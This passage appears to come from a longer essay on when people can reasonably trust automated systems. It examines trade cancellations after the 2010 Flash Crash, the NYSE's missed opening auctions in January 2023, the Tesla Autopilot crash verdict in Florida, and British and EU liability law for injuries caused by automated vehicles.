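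Penalties and financial losses help only if they affect the people making a decision while those people can still change it. Boeing lost billions of dollars over the MAX, far more than it would have spent on a second sensor, but the losses came years after the design decisions and fell largely on shareholders. The fines in the Air France case came 17 years after the crash and were too small to influence either company. British law may do better because it makes hiding safety information an offence even if no one has been hurt.

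Even supervisors who would suffer greatly from a failure may be unable to prevent it. The pilots of Air France 447 had full control of the aircraft, and their own lives depended on saving it, but they lacked reliable information and practice. Competence should therefore be a fifth condition, and for a supervisor it includes having enough time to act.

These conditions are useful to a pedestrian because they concern institutions. She cannot inspect a taxi's code, but she or a local newspaper can find out who pays the safety assessors, whether the regulator sees the company's test data, and whether the regulator has ever taken cars off the road. California's motorway ban is good evidence on the last point, and gives Californians better grounds for trusting their regulator than any statement about its commitment to safety would.

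The saver's position is worse. An exchange sees every order that reaches it and can halt trading within seconds, so it has evidence and power. But it earns fees from the firms whose programs it has to stop, and it sees only part of a market spread across many exchanges. The SEC is more independent and can demand records from all the exchanges, but it usually works out what happened only months after the trades. Neither fully meets the conditions alone, so the saver's trust has to depend on how well they work together, which he has almost no way to judge.

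## Whether cancelled trades and compensation can replace an appeal

When exchanges and regulators fail to prevent a false price, they can still undo some of the damage by cancelling trades. A collision can't be undone, so a court or an insurer can only ensure that someone pays the injured pedestrian. Whether either remedy is a fair substitute for an appeal depends on who gets it and whether the prospect of having to provide it makes firms more careful.

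### The 60 per cent cut-off

Stock exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, whose prices were so far from the market price that they were plainly mistakes. The exchange compares the trade's price with a reference price, such as the last sale before the trouble began. If the gap is big enough, the seller gets the shares back and the buyer gets the money back. In one version of its rules, Nasdaq set the minimum gap at 3 to 10 per cent for most shares, with a smaller percentage for more expensive ones.

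After the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, Nasdaq (2010) announced that it would cancel every trade made between 2.40 and 3 p.m. at a price more than 60 per cent away from that of the last trade at 2.40. It did this on its own initiative, in agreement with other exchanges, so investors didn't have to apply for a cancellation. It also announced that the decision "cannot be appealed".

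Suppose a share cost $50 at 2:40 p.m. and then its price fell. Farah and Gil each sold 100 shares as it dropped, and by the end of the day the price had recovered to $48.

| Seller | Sale price | Fall from $50 | Result | Holding at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | $19.90 | 60.2 per cent | Cancelled | Shares worth $4,800 |
| Gil | $20.10 | 59.8 per cent | Stands | $2,010 in cash |

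Gil sold at a slightly better price than Farah and ended up $2,790 worse off. Any cut-off will separate some people whose cases are almost the same, and a limit of 50 per cent would have done the same to other sellers. But Gil also had nobody to ask for an exception, and he couldn't have known the limit when he sold, because the exchanges agreed on it after the market closed.

Cancelling every trade that looks unfair could harm buyers. If the person who bought Farah's shares had already resold them at $45 when his purchase was cancelled, the resale would still stand. He would then owe 100 shares he no longer had, and buying them at $48 would cost him $300 more than he had received. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, trading firms that had paused that afternoon considered the chance of cancellations when deciding what to do next. A rule that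 cancelled trades very readily could therefore deter the buyers who might stop a fall in prices.

FOW reports that the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, but let many others stand at badly depressed prices. About 70 per cent of the securities that fell far enough for cancellation were exchange-traded funds, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Regulators wanted to know how far stop-loss orders, particularly those of ordinary investors, had added to the funds' fall. These orders are meant to limit losses by selling a holding automatically once its price drops to a chosen level, but in a collapse they may sell at whatever price is available.

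The regulators asked for a more consistent and predictable way of cancelling trades. The exchanges then changed their rules to set clearer standards and limit their own discretion (Federal Register, 2010). This makes the remedy more dependable, which matters if recourse is a robust good. It still isn't full recourse, because the exchange decides and the saver can only wait for the result.

### The missed auctions of January 2023

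On 24 January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) failed to hold opening auctions for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. An opening auction gathers orders before trading starts and matches them at a single price. That price normally determines the day's first limits on how high or low the security can trade.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (6 March 2026) traces the failure to maintenance done the evening before it. Staff had switched on a backup trading system. They tried to shut it down but sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. An automatic check of the backup failed, partly because the backup was still running, but staff blamed unfinished maintenance and marked the problem as resolved.

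During the night the backup sent quotes with a price of zero for the 2,824 securities. The main system received them through the market's shared data feed and treated them as a sign that the auctions had already happened. Staff discovered that both systems were running and shut down the backup at 1.48 a.m. They didn't know about the zero quotes, and the false information returned when the main system reconnected to the exchange's data system.

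When the market opened at 9.30, the main system skipped the auctions and went straight to ordinary trading. In 84 securities the first trades were so far from prices elsewhere that they set the day's trading limits at the wrong levels, and automatic pauses followed almost at once. One company's share price swung by more than 27 per cent within milliseconds. At 9.48 the exchange announced that all its systems were operational. Its staff realised at about 10.09 that some auctions had not taken place, but at 10.53 they still didn't know how many.

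More than 4,000 trades were cancelled, and the exchange paid over $5.77 million to member organisations that filed claims for trading losses. Members are firms, such as brokers, with direct access to the exchange. The SEC mentions no other recipients and did not report whether members passed any of the money on to customers. Bloomberg Law's *NYSE to Pay SEC $9 Million Tied to 2023 Market Outage Turmoil* (2026) quotes the exchange as saying that it "promptly compensated affected market participants", which also leaves it unclear whether customers received any money. The exchange neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. Its $9 million penalty went to the US Treasury.

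An ordinary investor who sold at a bad price that morning could ask her broker to make a claim. If the broker refused, she could try suing the exchange. The SEC did not rule out such suits, and the exchange agreed not to ask a court to subtract the penalty from any damages. But a lawyer would cost more than the few hundred dollars a small investor was likely to have lost. A saver in a pension fund would have found it even harder to claim, because he would first have had to discover that his fund had traded one of those securities at the wrong moment.

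The exchange now checks that each auction has taken place, and staff need a second approval to mark a failed check as resolved. Those changes protect every saver, including those who received nothing. It is harder to tell whether penalties prevent such failures. Davies (2018) reports that the exchange and its sister markets paid $14 million in 2018 over several infractions, including mistakes in handling a three-and-a-half-hour trading halt. The auctions failed five years later for a different reason, so the fine did not prevent every serious lapse, but we can't know how many it did prevent.

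### Proving a defect after a death

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He had pressed the accelerator, raising the speed to 62 miles an hour, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped when the car ran through an intersection and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

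Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a case in which the plaintiffs had never chosen to depend on Autopilot, and notes that this was new among such cases. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

Florida's courts have two tests for a defective product, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that not using it made the product unsafe.

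Plaintiffs may be able to meet both tests even when a system is opaque. Benavides's family and Angulo didn't have to explain how the software worked. They argued that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Jurors could judge the first two arguments without understanding how the car recognised a pedestrian.

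There was strong evidence for both. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Tesla's manual reserved automatic steering for highways and limited-access roads, yet the company let drivers use it on this two-lane rural road. In three months, McGee had ignored so many warnings that Autopilot shut off 23 times. He often pulled over, put the car in park and started again. Tesla has since introduced a seven-day suspension for such drivers.

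A driverless taxi could be a harder case. If its software failed to recognise a pedestrian and the taxi hit her, she might struggle to describe a better design for a program that even its makers can't explain. The consumer-expectations test would probably suit her better, since people reasonably expect a taxi to stop for an adult in plain view on a crossing.

She would still need the car's data. In the Key Largo case, Tesla said for years that it didn't have a crucial recording of what the car had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the car's computer from the police in 2024 and hired a hacker, who found the data within minutes. Tesla then acknowledged that its servers had held a copy all along. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the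 company to repay the cost of recovering it. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he couldn't recover the data from a crash today.

The data helped both sides. They showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at 116 feet, but did not brake or warn McGee about either. At that speed, the car covered 170 feet in less than two seconds. Tesla argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, and he agreed that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

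### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as compensation, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

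Tesla appealed the verdict. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw it out or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million. The case was still pending in August, more than seven years after the crash.

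The Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that supports Tesla, argues that makers who add one safety feature will be punished for not adding others, so they will stop adding any. It also points out that a car which brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake when there is no hazard and cause a rear-end collision. This is a reasonable objection to requiring such braking in 2019, but a much weaker one to restricting where Autopilot works, since a driver who cannot switch it on simply has to drive. The court order also cites evidence that at least two other manufacturers already limited where drivers could use their systems. However, the plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot.

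### Paying first and arguing later

Part 1 of Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. An injured pedestrian has to show that the car was driving itself and caused her injury, but she doesn't have to find a defect or prove that anyone was careless. Ordinary motor insurance covers a driver's fault, but the law firm Hogan Lovells explains that in an automated vehicle the fault is more likely to lie with the vehicle.

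According to another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills, the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An insurer is better placed than a pedestrian to pursue a carmaker, because it can afford engineers and may have seen several similar crashes where the pedestrian has seen one. It also has a reason to examine the cars before anyone is hurt, since it would lose money by insuring a dangerous fleet too cheaply.

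Section 3 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* allows a smaller payment if the injured person was partly to blame, for instance by running into the road without looking. As passed, the Act covers only vehicles on a list that the transport secretary publishes. It also provides money but no explanation. If the insurer and the manufacturer settle privately, the injured person and others who use the crossing may never learn why the car didn't stop.

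The European Union still requires proof of a defect but has made it easier to provide. Member states must bring the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A taxi already on the road by then will therefore stay under the old rules, even if it hits someone in 2027.

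Two articles of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) matter most for opaque systems. Under Article 9, once an injured person has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the maker must disclose relevant evidence that it holds. Article 10 tells courts when to presume that a product was defective:

- The maker has failed to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
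- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the injured person has shown that a defect is likely.

The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions. In a case like the one in Key Largo, a company that failed to produce the car's data would have to show that the car was not defective, so it would have a strong reason to search its servers properly. American courts use presumptions too. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017.

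An earlier European ruling could be even more useful to a wheelchair user whom a taxi failed to detect. According to Mondaq, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. If courts applied this reasoning to taxis, she could rely on evidence that the same software often missed wheelchair users, and wouldn't have to explain why it missed her. She would need the company's failure counts and mileage, which she might be able to get under Article 9.

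None of this helps the saver, whose loss is a smaller pension. The directive is for people who suffer physical injury or damage to property, as National Law Review's *EU Publishes New Product Liability Directive* (2024) explains.

### What the prospect of paying adds beforehand

The best argument for relying on liability is that it gives companies a reason to fix faults before anyone is hurt. Suppose a fault in a taxi's software will injure ten people, each of whom will lose the equivalent of $5 million, and fixing it now would cost $20 million. A company that expects to pay for all the harm would owe $50 million, so it will fix the fault. If only one victim in five can prove a defect, the company expects to pay $10 million and saves money by leaving the fault alone.

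Punitive damages and rules that make defects easier to prove both push a company's expected bill back up. But the Chamber of Commerce is right that a very large, unpredictable award could also discourage useful technology. Disclosure and presumptions are probably the better way to close the gap, because they make a company more likely to pay for the harm it caused without depending on one jury's view of how much punishment it deserves.

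This calculation almost entirely omits small losses spread over many people. A trading fault that costs 100,000 savers $50 each does $5 million of damage, but none of them has a good reason to sue and most will never notice. A regulator's fine can still make the firm more careful, which better protects the savers in future, but they don't get their money back if the fine goes to the Treasury.

Trials can also give evidence to people outside the case. The public learned about McGee's 23 shut-offs because Benavides's family and Angulo turned down a confidential settlement. Tesla had settled at least four similar cases before trial, and private settlements give outsiders much less evidence. The families of the 737 MAX victims likewise found it easier to get money than a public examination of what Boeing had done. Even in an open trial, the evidence is mainly about old software. The jury reached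 its verdict six years after the crash, and it awarded money without requiring Tesla to change Autopilot.

If a pedestrian knows before she steps off the kerb that the operator's insurer must pay, that courts can demand the car's data, and that earlier victims have won their cases, she has some reason to expect the company to be careful. That reason is only as strong as the company's expectation of being caught, and it gives her no information about how often the cars fail. It would also be weak if the company could pay for every injury out of a small part of its profits.

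A dependable rule for cancelling trades would do more than that for the saver, because it could leave him almost where he would have been without the fault. He could then reasonably accept programs that sometimes go wrong. Angulo can use his award to pay for care, but Naibel Benavides Leon is dead and cannot receive anything. "My sister is not here," Neima Benavides told reporters after the verdict. When the risk is death, a promise of compensation gives a person reason to trust a system only to the extent that it makes the death less likely.
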